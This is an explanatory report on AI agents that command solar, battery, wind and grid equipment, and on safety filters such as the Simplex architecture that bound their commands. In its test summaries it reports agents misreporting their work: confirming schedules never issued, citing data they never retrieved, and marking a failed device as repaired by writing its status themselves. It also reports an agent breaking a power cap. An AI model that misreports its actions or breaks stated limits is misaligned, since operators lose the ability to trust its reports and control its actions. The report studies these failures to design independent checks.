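The Chinese manufacturer Sigenergy unveiled SigenAgent on 29 May 2026. It turns a user's stated goal, such as lower bills or secure backup power, into commands for solar panels, batteries and car chargers. Sigenergy (2026) describes four agents. Energy Manager plans a household's strategy from its consumption, solar output, stored energy and tariff. Power Trader times charging and discharging for variable prices and for virtual power plants, which are groups of small installations run together. System Doctor diagnoses faults, and Business Assistant analyses company data.

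The authority level is unclear. In its June announcement, Sigenergy says Energy Manager acts "only after the user confirms", but also describes SigenAgent as working autonomously around the clock. In its launch article, Sigenergy says explicit approval is required only for "critical parameter changes", which it does not list. Both accounts could be accurate if the user confirms a strategy once and the software then sends setpoints all night. The user would then have approved a goal, and the individual commands would fall under *write within limits*. Sigenergy describes no separate approval step for Power Trader's charging decisions.

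It is also unclear whether SigenAgent is a language-model agent in the strict sense. SolarQuotes' *Sigenergy review* describes the company's app as powered by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. But in TaiyangNews' *Sigenergy Launches AI Agent For Solar & Storage*, chief executive Tony Xu says that Sigenergy's own agent governs critical operations, rather than large language models. A language model may therefore interpret the request while another program calculates the setpoints. This would prevent some errors, such as an impossible charging power, but the system could still carry out a goal that the language model had misunderstood.

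The agent sits above a battery management system, also made by Sigenergy, and pre-programmed strategies that keep the installation running when the network fails. Sigenergy does not say whether these strategies also take over when the agent is online but giving bad commands.

Sigenergy reports that AI dispatch cut the cost of grid electricity in Poland by roughly half, and that average bills across about 2,500 Swedish installations fell by 70.3%. SigenAgent was only due for release that month, so these results can't come from its general use and presumably describe the company's earlier AI mode. The announcement doesn't give the baseline. If the comparison is with a home that has no battery, much of the saving comes from the battery itself.

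PV Tech's *The power of AI in optimizing energy bills*, a case study of one British home with a 19 kWh battery, compares savings with and without the AI mode over ten months. It reports extra savings of up to 44.56% "on certain dates", a figure for the best days. The evidence for SigenAgent's savings and safety still comes from the company that sells it, although pv Europe's *SignenMate 2700 Ultra brings AI to balcony solar* reports that a small plug-in battery with the assistant is already on sale.

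WHES, another Chinese supplier, sells larger batteries to businesses. In China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026), a plant manager tells WHES's energy management system that urgent orders are due the next afternoon and asks it to put production first and charge the batteries while morning power is cheap. The system produces a complete schedule within seconds. The article does not say whether the manager must approve the schedule before it runs.

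TaiyangNews' *WHES's Ancillary Market-Ready C&I ESS At Intersolar* describes a battery storage system whose software reviews prices, consumption, solar output and market rules every 15 minutes, and an embedded AI agent generates the strategy. One battery cabinet can deliver 125 kW and store 261 kWh. Its smoke sensors signal the battery management system (BMS), which releases a fire-suppressing aerosol inside the affected pack. Because the BMS also triggers fire suppression, an agent should have no permission to change BMS settings.

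In *WHES OS EMS*, a promotional text in pv magazine, WHES says its software offers remote starting and stopping, millisecond links to the BMS and inverters, and close links between fire protection and temperature control. It does not say which of these functions the agent can use. WHES also claims 10–15% higher annual returns and more than 800 completed projects, but it published those figures before launching the agent on 2 June 2026, so they are evidence about the older energy management system.

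### An outside test of language-model scheduling

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), researchers at British universities, independently tested the same general kind of agent as SigenAgent and the WHES product, but did not test either product. They tested five language models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger for a home on a half-hourly tariff. The agent could look up prices and weather, find cheap periods, commit to a start time or report that a request was impossible. The test used archived data and simulated requests, with no battery and no physical appliances.

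On ordinary days, every model completed at least 97% of the three-appliance tasks when it called its tools through a structured interface, and the typical schedule cost almost exactly the same as the mathematical optimum. Results were worse when software had to extract the commands from free text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed half its runs that way. In most of its failures with a single appliance, it confirmed a schedule to the user without having issued any command.

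The models differed more when the cheapest schedule broke a rule. Across 13 difficult scenarios, compliance ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 50% for Llama-3.3. One rule capped the home's power at 9 kW. The car charger draws 7.4 kW and the washing machine 2 kW, so running both at once takes 9.4 kW. GPT-4o-mini had found the cheapest possible schedule in every run of the ordinary test, but it exceeded the cap in every run, which an owner could not have seen from the electricity bill.

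Models also sometimes gave a correct explanation and then issued a wrong command. In one scenario with no slack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly stated a 6.30 am deadline, then committed a start time half an hour too late. Instructions to put hard limits before cost helped some models but made Llama-3.3 worse. Jonah and colleagues conclude that ordinary code should check every committed schedule before any device acts on it. The five models are no longer the strongest available, so the failure rates may be out of date, but such a check does not depend on the model being reliable.

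In the same test, three of the agents produced electricity costs of £24.63 to £25.00 over seven archived days, compared with £24.62 for a conventional optimiser that used only prices and £51.27 for a simple midnight timer. The savings came from scheduling, which an optimiser could have done at least as well. The language model's benefit was that a resident could state a request in ordinary words.

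### Solar farms

At many solar farms, the bidding platform is the software that most regularly affects output. If a farm's bid sets a minimum price of zero and the market price turns negative, the market operator lowers the farm's target and the inverters reduce output. RenewEconomy notes that renewable plants relied on bidding software before large batteries did, partly because the plants' strategies were simple.

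*Autonomous Energy*, from the American national laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), describes algorithms that ran 20 devices on a farm as a single virtual power plant. The 785 kW system included solar panels, batteries, fuel cells and a microturbine. It shows that software can balance several power sources on a working site, but algorithms can do this without learning.

Tracker software moves the solar panels. On a clear day, it can calculate the sun's position from the time and location and angle each row so that it does not shade the next. Some products also adjust for cloud and uneven ground. None of this needs a language model, and much of it can be done without machine learning.

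The same motors protect the panels in a storm, but hail and high wind can require different positions, and a thunderstorm can bring both at once. Operators tilt the rows steeply against hail so stones strike at a glancing angle. If a stone falls vertically onto a row tilted at 60°, it directs a quarter as much energy into the glass as it would on a flat row, since cos² 60° = 0.25. Strong wind can drive stones more squarely into the glass, so the direction the row faces also matters. In high wind, many trackers lie nearly flat, while others hold a set tilt to avoid twisting oscillations.

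Rows of solar trackers take minutes to move, so a stow command sent after the first hailstones fall comes too late. A learned forecast could trigger the stow earlier. Because cancelling a stow is more dangerous than ordering one, an owner could let an agent order stows but not cancel them. Even then, a false hail warning in strong wind could tilt the rows into a worse position. Fixed rules for the tracker's structural limits therefore need to take priority over the forecast.

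In *GreenBridge.AI redefines renewable energy operations with agentic AI on AWS*, Datla promotes agents for solar, wind and battery operators as a more efficient replacement for manual, fragmented work. Datla does not make clear whether the agents may move a tracker or change an inverter's output.

### Wind farms

Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, which reduces the output of turbines behind it. Wake steering turns the front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake passes to one side of them. The front turbine loses some power, so the farm's total output rises only if the turbines behind gain more. If a 20° offset reduces the front turbine's output by 0.2 MW and adds 0.3 MW downstream, the farm gains 0.1 MW, but a small change in wind direction can turn that gain into a loss.

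Michael Howland of MIT and colleagues tested wake steering at a commercial wind farm in India. They reported in Nature Energy in 2022 that it raised energy production by about 1.2% across all wind speeds, and by about 3% at speeds between 6 and 8 metres per second. They chose the yaw angles with a physical model of the airflow, adjusted with data from the site. The trial is evidence for coordinated yaw control, but it did not test reinforcement learning or language-model agents.

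Wake steering can increase energy output, but it can also change the fatigue of blades, bearings and towers. A rotor held at an angle to the wind meets uneven forces during each rotation, and a shifted wake may cover only half of the next rotor downwind. An owner would therefore need load measurements as well as output figures before allowing larger yaw offsets.

### Large power plants and grid control rooms

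Suppliers to large power plants describe a more limited role for AI. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes AI that works alongside the control system, advising operators without controlling the process. Emerson's Ovation Virtual Advisor answers questions from plant documents and operating data, identifies unusual behaviour and suggests causes. Newer Ovation AI Agents guide people through tasks such as start-up, shutdown and alarm management, while conventional control logic still operates the equipment.

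Emerson also writes, more generally, that AI does not directly control plant operations. This describes its own products, but the learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are exceptions elsewhere in industry. POWER Magazine's *Generative AI at the Edge* says that generating companies have used machine learning for decades, including to help tune control loops. In tuning, a model influences the settings of a controller that then runs by itself, so AI can affect a control loop without being part of the live loop.

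Siemens Energy has a similar view to Emerson. In Larson (2026), *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, the company's Mark Robens argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data. Siemens Energy also sells AI software for managing equipment, which POWER Magazine describes as support for local and remote teams. These descriptions are about helping staff and give no evidence that an agent has permission to command a turbine.

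Grid operators use agents daily, again as advisers. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel organised by OATI, the software vendor where Khuhro is a senior vice president. The California grid operator, CAISO, uses OATI's agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service across much of the western United States. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or a little over three minutes each.

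The agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or about one second per request. They check market effects, compare each request with past outages and flag anything unusual. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. For safety, the rate at which the agents miss serious conflicts matters more than their speed, but Khuhro does not give that rate. A mistaken approval could leave the grid without a line or power plant that it needs, even though the agent never operates a switch.

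The other panellists were cautious about giving agents more authority. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models can produce types of grid data that do not exist and can fail to follow instructions. The laboratory's proposed agents would call conventional power-flow software and then test a suggested action against possible equipment failures. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, wants people to retain manual control. In both designs, an agent can do substantial work before a decision but has no authority to carry it out.

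### Authority levels by system

In the table, "unpublished" means that the supplier's public description does not settle what the system may command.

| System | Plant type | Kind of AI | Authority level | What sits beneath it | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Grid batteries, solar and wind | Learned price forecasts with a fixed optimiser | Write within limits, through bids | Market dispatch, site controls and BMS | Fluence, the vendor |
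| Autobidder | Grid batteries | Machine learning, statistics and optimisation | Write; command limits unpublished | Megapack's own controls | Tesla, the vendor |
| Envision's AI agents | Grid and business batteries | Learning method unpublished | Adjust inverter behaviour; limits unpublished | Unpublished for the control-loop function | pv magazine, from company interviews |
| SigenAgent | Home and business solar, batteries and chargers | Company's own agent; language model's role unclear | Write after approval for critical changes; otherwise unclear | BMS and pre-programmed offline strategies | Sigenergy, the vendor |
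| WHES OS | Business batteries | AI agent that accepts plain language | Creates schedules; approval step unpublished | BMS, sensors and fire suppression | China Daily and TaiyangNews; no outside measurement |
| GreenBridge.AI | Solar, wind and batteries | AI agents | Unpublished | Unpublished | Datla, the company's co-founder |
| Tracker control | Solar farms | Usually fixed rules; sometimes forecasts | Write within limits | Motor controls and structural limits | General engineering practice |
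| Wake-steering trial in India | Wind farm | Physical model adjusted with site data | Write yaw offsets | Turbine controllers | Field trial by Howland and colleagues |
| Ovation advisor and agents | Large power plants | AI assistants | Read and recommend | Operators and conventional control | Emerson, the vendor |
| Siemens Energy software | Large power plants | AI for equipment management | Supports staff; write access unpublished | Plant control system | POWER Magazine |
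| OATI's agents at CAISO | Regional grid | Generative AI agents | Read and recommend | Human reviewers and outage procedures | Khuhro, the vendor |

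## Experiments in simulators and on laboratory equipment

Vendors seldom publish how often their agents fail, but laboratory studies count failures because researchers can break a simulated pump ten times and record what the agent does each time. Most of the recent studies test language-model agents. Some also measure how long an agent takes to decide, which limits which control layers of a battery plant it could work in.

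### A language model in charge of two heaters

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes two tests at Imperial College London. In one, a language-model agent controlled two small heaters on Arduino-based laboratory kits, while a fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The agent had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target by setting each one's power between 0 and 0.3 W.

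Every decision went through a cycle of proposing, checking and retrying. Suppose the average temperature is one degree too low, and the language model proposes 0.35 W for the fan-cooled heater and 0.10 W for the other. The first check passes because it estimates that these powers would bring the average closer to the target. The second fails because 0.35 W is over the heater's limit. The software writes a new prompt that gives the reason, and the language model proposes 0.30 W and 0.15 W. Both checks pass, so the software sets the heaters to these powers.

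In the general design, a fallback controller or a human operator takes over if no proposal passes the checks within a fixed number of attempts. The heater software instead applied the best action available when the attempts ran out. That is harmless at 0.3 W, but the same rule could send a battery a setpoint that the checks had just rejected.

On the physical heaters, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and missed the target by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a conventional PID controller. The gap was wider in a simulated copy of the rig, where the agent's average error was 0.62 degrees and the PID controller's was 0.21. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 in the simulation, and two Llama models run on a local computer had average errors of about two degrees. Vyas and Mercangöz call the agent's performance similar to PID's. That is fair for the physical rig, but they report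 only one figure per configuration and don't show how much results varied across repeated runs.

On the physical rig, the agent took an average of 34 seconds per decision, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds across 53 decisions. In the simulation it averaged 12 seconds, although one decision took 93. Part of the difference arose because the simulated heaters paused while the agent worked, whereas the real ones kept heating under the previous command. The real readings therefore drifted away from the language model's predictions, which led to more rejected proposals and longer delays. The checks rejected 59 proposals on the physical rig, 20 of them for exceeding the power limits.

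Some of the language model's errors came from faulty physical reasoning. In one comparison, it predicted a temperature rise of 3.7 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second, while the correct equations gave about 0.5. The model had used one large calculation step where the problem needed many small ones. In other cases it ignored heat losses, or gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter.

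For the other test, Vyas and Mercangöz generated 180 random state machines, which are maps of a plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. The agent had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always succeeded within five retries, usually at the first attempt. A small Llama model succeeded in only 30% of the largest cases, and often resubmitted a route that the checker had already rejected.

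A standard search algorithm solves this puzzle exactly and almost instantly. A language model is more useful when the information about a fault is in manuals, diagrams and alarm texts that nobody has turned into a map.

### Fault recovery in simulated process plants

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use a database linking a plant's equipment, operating states, limits and known faults. Separate monitoring software identifies the fault. A language model then chooses a state to move to, and a second call to the model chooses the commands. A simulator runs the commands, and ordinary code checks the result against the plant's interlocks and limits. If no proposal passes in time, a fallback takes over.

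The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The first plant was a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from all five faults in all 50 runs without a retry. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41. (The published totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which appear to include ten fault-free runs per model.)

GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, but when the main pump was degraded, it often switched that pump on as well. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 switch-on commands were wrong. A checker therefore has to look for commands that should not be there as well as for missing ones. Retries fixed fewer than half of the runs that went wrong in this way, although they corrected every error in the scenarios with a failed pump, a clog or a leak.

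The second plant was a simulated chemical reactor. Three PID loops held its temperature, liquid level and inflow, and the agent could change only their setpoints. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck almost closed, succeeding in 4 of 10 runs, and no retry helped. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10 runs with that fault, typically after about two retries.

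When deposits fouled the reactor's cooling surfaces, the cooling soon reached its maximum and the temperature kept rising. The agent recovered by reducing the inflow, which cut both the heat from the reaction and the plant's output. Giving up production to stay within a limit is sensible, but an agent rewarded only for output would have no reason to do it.

Vyas and colleagues counted a reactor run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even when the plant kept operating, so the failure rates are not accident rates. The tests were easier than a real fault because the monitoring software identified the fault for the agent, and the simulator that checked each proposal already contained a model of it. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that such a check cannot cover a fault nobody has modelled. They did not include a conventional recovery program for comparison, so the results don't show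 whether the plants needed a language model.

An average run took 33 to 41 seconds for the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds for the reactor, although a single call to the language model took only two or three seconds. In the mixing unit, repeated steps, data retrieval, simulation, checks and retries took up the rest of the time. A faster language model would therefore remove only part of the delay.

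### A planner without authority to execute

The same group set out the reasoning behind this design in a companion paper without performance figures (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*). They consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because their outputs vary and they can invent components or ignore actuator limits. The language model therefore acts only as a planner. In simplified form, the rule is:

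apply action a only if V(x, a) = accept

Here x is the plant's state and V is the validator, a program outside the language model. Conventional controllers still run the fast control loops.

The tutorial compares two kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks the agent's proposal against a description of the plant, for example whether a valve exists and whether the next operating state is reachable. This takes almost no time, so the agent can retry many times, but the validator would accept a temperature setpoint that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation catches that error but takes longer, so the agent has time for fewer retries. Good feedback then matters more, and the tutorial recommends telling the language model which limit its proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator.

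"Without authority to execute" describes only the language model. If the validator accepts a command, the software sends it to the plant without asking a person, so the plant's owner is relying on the validator. On the six-level scale, the language model can only recommend, but the combined system is at the level *write within limits*.

The tutorial also lists situations where a language model is the wrong tool: plants where existing rules already cover the problem, faults that need a response within milliseconds, and cases with so few possible faults that fixed logic is enough. Even for suitable plants, it recommends that owners record the exact model version and replay a set of past faults after every update, because a cloud provider may change a model without notice.

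### Three controllers in one greenhouse

*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared three kinds of controller on the same physical equipment, a miniature greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 cm with a live plant, a 100 W heater and a fan. The controllers had to make the air temperature follow a changing target.

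The first controller used model predictive control, a conventional method that simulates the next few steps, picks the best sequence of commands, carries out the first command and then recalculates. The second was a reinforcement-learning controller trained for 100,000 steps on a model of the greenhouse. The third was a language-model agent based on GPT-4o. Some versions of the agent received only the current temperatures and the target, and others could search past data or test commands on a predictive model.

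Predictive control had the smallest average error. The reinforcement-learning controller came close, and the language-model versions varied widely. But the temperature sensor was accurate only to within 0.5°C, and Rasheed and colleagues conclude that they can hardly call any controller the best. They do not report the number of repeat runs or how long the language model took to answer.

The controllers differed more clearly in behaviour than in accuracy. When its reward did not penalise equipment use, the reinforcement-learning controller left the fan on for the whole experiment, so the heater had to run continuously too. The temperature curve was smooth and did not show this waste. A version with a penalty for fan use ran the fan only when the greenhouse needed cooling, but it was somewhat less accurate.

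Changing the wording of the prompt had a similar effect on the language model. In Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), *Large Language Models for Control*, a prompt that prioritized low fan use reduced it. The versions with predictive models then followed the target less closely whenever the temperature had to fall, because the fan was the main means of cooling. Access to tools made the agents more responsive to instructions but did not reliably reduce their error.

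The same paper describes a command that the agent issued without the required evidence. The agent was supposed to consult an earlier experiment before raising the temperature from 28.4 to 31°C, but its search for the measurements never ran. It still set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which would cool the greenhouse, and cited "historical data" as the reason. Rasheed and colleagues propose that ordinary code should block any command for which the agent has not retrieved the required evidence.

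### Stored energy in homes and microgrids

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested nine language models on a home that had to run on its car's battery during a power cut. The home's control software was real, but its devices were simulated. Each agent prepared for the outage, rationed the battery during it and repaired device settings afterwards. Each model ran once under every combination of three warning periods, 15 sets of starting conditions and two versions of the instructions, for a total of 810 runs.

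The best models fixed most faults after the outage. With the original instructions, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash fixed 96% and Qwen3.8-27B fixed 94%, compared with 20% for GPT-5-nano. During the outage, Qwen met 84% of the demand from critical devices, including medical equipment, and had 20% of the battery left on average. The researchers wanted at least 30% left so the residents could evacuate by car.

They then used an automatic procedure to improve the instructions. With Qwen, the battery's remaining charge rose to 28%, but the share of critical demand met fell to 62%, and to 47% in outages without warning. Results for five other models also showed more remaining charge and less critical demand met. The battery, the software and the language model stayed the same. An owner who does not retest the agent after editing its prompt could miss a change of this size.

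Runs went wrong in very different ways. One agent recognised that it should charge the car but wrongly concluded that it had no suitable tool. Another switched off the fridge, which the home's settings listed as critical. GPT-5-nano responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report.

GPT-5-mini's error was more serious for anyone who relies on automatic checks. When a smart plug failed to reconnect, the agent published a message marking it as online, then used that status as proof that the repair had worked. Reading a value back after a command, as the air-handling plant's software in *Narrow and Deep* does, is useful only if the agent can't write to the source of the reading. At a battery, the confirmation should come from a meter or the BMS.

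These results show large differences between language models, but Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not compare them with a conventional controller. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) gives an idea of how well one would perform. It covers a full year at a commercial site with solar panels, a battery and prices that vary by time of day. A simple predictive controller that used only the previous day's data achieved 99.2% of the result of an optimiser that knew the future perfectly, so even a flawless agent could improve on it by less than 1% under that tariff.

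A language model may be more useful for setting up the optimiser than for replacing it. In *TDMOpt* (2026), a language model picks components from a library and assembles the equations for scheduling a grid with microgrids. A conventional solver then computes the schedule. On 30 daily tasks for each of two simulated grids, TDMOpt always produced a valid set of equations, while a comparison method with the same inputs did so on 26.7% of tasks for one grid and 10% for the other. Its schedules cost modestly more than those from a fixed set of equations, but they kept all voltages within limits, which the fixed set did not.

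Designs that let a language model choose the physical action handle bad answers in different ways. *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) describes an agent that charges a simulated cell. Fixed rules cap the charging rate, voltage and duration, and stop charging at a temperature limit. If the agent twice produces a command that the software can't read, the cell instead charges for 60 seconds at a low rate that would take five hours to fill it. Training penalises the agent each time the rules intervene, so it learns to stay within them.

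*A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) describes one language model that issues actions for a reactor, a turbine and a generator. The model answers each request once, without revising the action or testing it in a simulator first. This saves time, but it leaves only other equipment to detect a bad action.

### Learned controllers without a language model

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has tested an AI controller on commercial inverters (Sandia National Laboratories, *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*). The controller coordinates solar inverters, batteries and other devices to keep the voltage of a local grid within limits. Sandia does not state how the controller learned, so the results can't count as evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

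After computer simulations, the team ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connected real inverters and battery hardware to a grid simulated by a computer in real time. The researchers could create sudden voltage swings without endangering anyone's supply. They could also see how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down, which their simulations had not captured well. Sandia reports that the controller passed, but does not say how long the delays were or how many tests it ran.

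The team then tested the controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. At one, a university microgrid that includes a data centre, it ran for one full day and stayed off for another. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the intended value. Two days are too few to separate the controller's effect from differences in weather and demand. Still, this is the only experiment in this section that went from simulation to real power equipment and then to a working grid.

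Reinforcement learning did less well in a faster task. *Physically Consistent SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) for Microgrid Identification* (2026) compares ways to keep the frequency of a simulated microgrid stable. The reinforcement-learning controller failed to do so. A conventional PI controller, a simpler relative of PID, recovered after changes in load, but it began to oscillate when the microgrid connected to the main grid and did not recover after disconnection. The paper's own method succeeded throughout. Because the paper is promoting that method, the other controllers may not have been tuned as well as possible.

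In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) let a reinforcement-learning agent decide whether to restart equipment during a cyberattack. Their test network, which exists only in software, has three supervisory computers and two PLCs that control two water tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can then wait, restart one computer, restart one tank process or restart everything. A restart locks the intruder out by changing addresses and passwords, but it can also interrupt production.

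The agent learned from a table of penalties, in which it loses 10 points for each step that a tank process is under the attacker's control and 3 points for restarting the process. A simple rule based on the same penalties would restart a tank process once the estimated probability of tampering passed 30%, because the expected penalty for waiting one more step would then exceed the penalty for restarting (0.3 × 10 = 3). At 30%, seven in ten restarts would interrupt a healthy process.

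The best agent did better than such a rule in simulation. Le and Stadler then tested it in the more realistic software network, in 20 episodes of 50 minutes against each of three attackers. It performed nearly as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. However, Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent estimates the state of the network with a model of the attacker's behavior, and a real intruder may behave differently.

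The bigger gap is that a restart carries the same 3-point penalty whatever the tank is doing. On a real site, restarting a controller in the middle of a hazardous step is more dangerous than restarting it at standstill. Le and Stadler state that they have not yet considered operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they move to an industrial test site.

### From small rigs to a 100 MW battery

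The table compares the experiments that used an agent as a controller and have reported results. Success rates cannot be compared between rows because each study defined success differently.

| Plant | Controller | Amount of testing | Baseline | Result | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two physical heaters | GPT-3.5 | 53 timed decisions | PID | Average error 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 | 34 s on average, up to 73 s |
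| Simulated mixing unit | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 50 runs with faults each | None | 50 and 41 successes | 33 and 41 s per run |
| Simulated reactor | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 30 runs each | None | 28 and 23 successes | 52 and 43 s per run |
| Physical miniature greenhouse | GPT-4o; reinforcement learning | Repeats unpublished | Predictive control | No clear ranking | Unpublished |
| Simulated home with a car battery | Nine language models | 810 runs | None | 4% to 96% of faults fixed, depending on model and prompt | Unpublished; at most 30 steps |
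| Real inverters, then a microgrid | AI, method unstated | One day on and one off in the field | Controller off | Voltage closer to its intended value | Unpublished |
| Water tanks in software | Reinforcement learning | 20 episodes per attacker | Agent with full view of the attack | Costs close to the baseline | One decision every 30 s |

Language-model agents come closest to matching conventional controllers when the plant changes slowly and there are few choices. Jonah and colleagues found the same with home appliances, where the agents nearly matched an optimiser on ordinary days. The agents do worse when they have to calculate how a temperature will change, or when two goals conflict. Their explanations also often fail to match their actions. For example, an agent may report a repair that never happened or justify a command with data it never saw. An operator who reads only the explanations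 would approve many of these commands.

The decision times are too long for some uses at the 100 MW battery. In 34 seconds, ERCOT sends eight new setpoints, and any fast frequency response is long over. The delay hardly matters for scheduling, because even at full power the battery moves less than 1 MWh in that time. In a survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) similarly conclude that a language model may adjust goals over seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller handles responses needed within milliseconds.

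Du and Chan also treat a failed call to a language model like a lost message in a control network, after which the last setting stays in force. The example battery would then keep discharging at 40 MW until something else intervened. An expiry time on each setpoint would limit this, provided a fallback controller takes over when the setpoint expires.

At a real site, the software would have to repeat the check on a slow agent's command with new measurements just before sending it. If the validator tests the command only against readings from the start of a 34-second decision, it approves the command for a plant that has since changed. The problem did not arise with the simulated heaters, because they paused while the agent decided. None of these experiments included a proof that the checks hold for every possible command.

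Because the rigs were small, the researchers could also let an agent make mistakes. Two 0.3 W heaters cannot start a fire, and a miniature greenhouse can at worst overheat a plant. This makes the rigs useful for finding out how agents fail. But they had no neighbouring equipment for a mistake to spread to, no technicians at work and no cells close to thermal runaway. A one-degree error is tolerable on a heater but may not be in a battery module already near its limit.

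Many of the language models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, but small samples would still be a problem. Even GPT-4.1-mini's 50 successes in 50 runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, an agent handling one fault a week would fail about three times a year. The outcome of each failure would depend on the fallback, and the reactor experiment recorded when the fallback took over but not how well it protected the plant.

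## How engineering theory would bound an agent's commands

Engineers can prove that certain bad commands will never reach the equipment, even if they can't prove that an agent will always choose well. The proof is about a small program between the agent and the plant, so it holds whether the commands come from a reinforcement-learning controller or a language model. At the 100 MW battery, the full arrangement consists of the agent, a safety filter, a fallback controller and an independent protection system. The filter checks each command against the operating envelope, which is the set of plant states and commands that engineers have declared safe in advance.

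### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding a complex controller with a simple one goes back to Simplex, a design that *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed to make upgrades safe. In one of the paper's examples, a research department improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the PLC code had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down.

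Simplex divides a plant's states into operational, hazardous and mishap states. Mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between normal operation and a mishap. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. In an invented example, a battery that normally runs below 40°C and whose cells suffer damage at 60°C has a margin of 20 degrees.

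All communication between the untrusted program and the outside world must pass through a trusted safety unit, because the unit could not lock the program out if it had another route. A battery whose agent also has a maintenance login to the inverters breaks this rule, however good its filter is. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer must keep balanced on its end. They invited audiences to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and the bugs could not degrade the control.

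*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow and proven correct, and the other is fast and unproven. A simple check can show whether the fast program's output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

In plant control, there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to judge the state the command would lead to. The checker rejects a command that might make the plant unstable and allows any other, even though it may not be correct.

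The fallback controller has to take over while it can still keep the plant safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The aircraft should always fly in conditions that the simpler controller can handle. At a battery, the fallback might be to stop charging and discharging. If the measured cell temperature can rise another 3 degrees after the current stops, the filter has to intervene at least 3 degrees below the limit.

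The filter also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the agent, one crash can stop all three. Sha suggests building the simple controller into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it.

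*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that engineers have since used Simplex with learned software, including reinforcement learning. They disagree about how much of the safeguard needs proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires proof for the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup controller's safety. The first approach is practical for a battery because the backup controller can be a short program that ramps power down to zero.

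### Three roles for a language model

The filter must check different things depending on what the agent sends. A language model can tune a proven controller, propose setpoints for it, or command the actuators directly. Du and Chan argue that the guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop.

Tuning means choosing the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts. A PID controller has three, called gains, which weight the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In an example in *When control meets large language models* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed gains of 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4 for a test plant. The plant responded in under a second and overshot its target by about 20%. With the same overshoot, a 40 MW command to the battery would briefly produce 48 MW. An engineer could discover this in a simulation before using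 the gains.

Du and Chan rate tuning best for balancing capability and guarantees, because the proven controller still runs the plant. That rating makes sense when someone tests the gains before use. It is less convincing when the model changes them on a running plant, since Du and Chan also report that hardly anyone has analysed stability when a language model triggers switches between control modes. On the six-level scale of authority, live tuning belongs under *change limits or control logic*.

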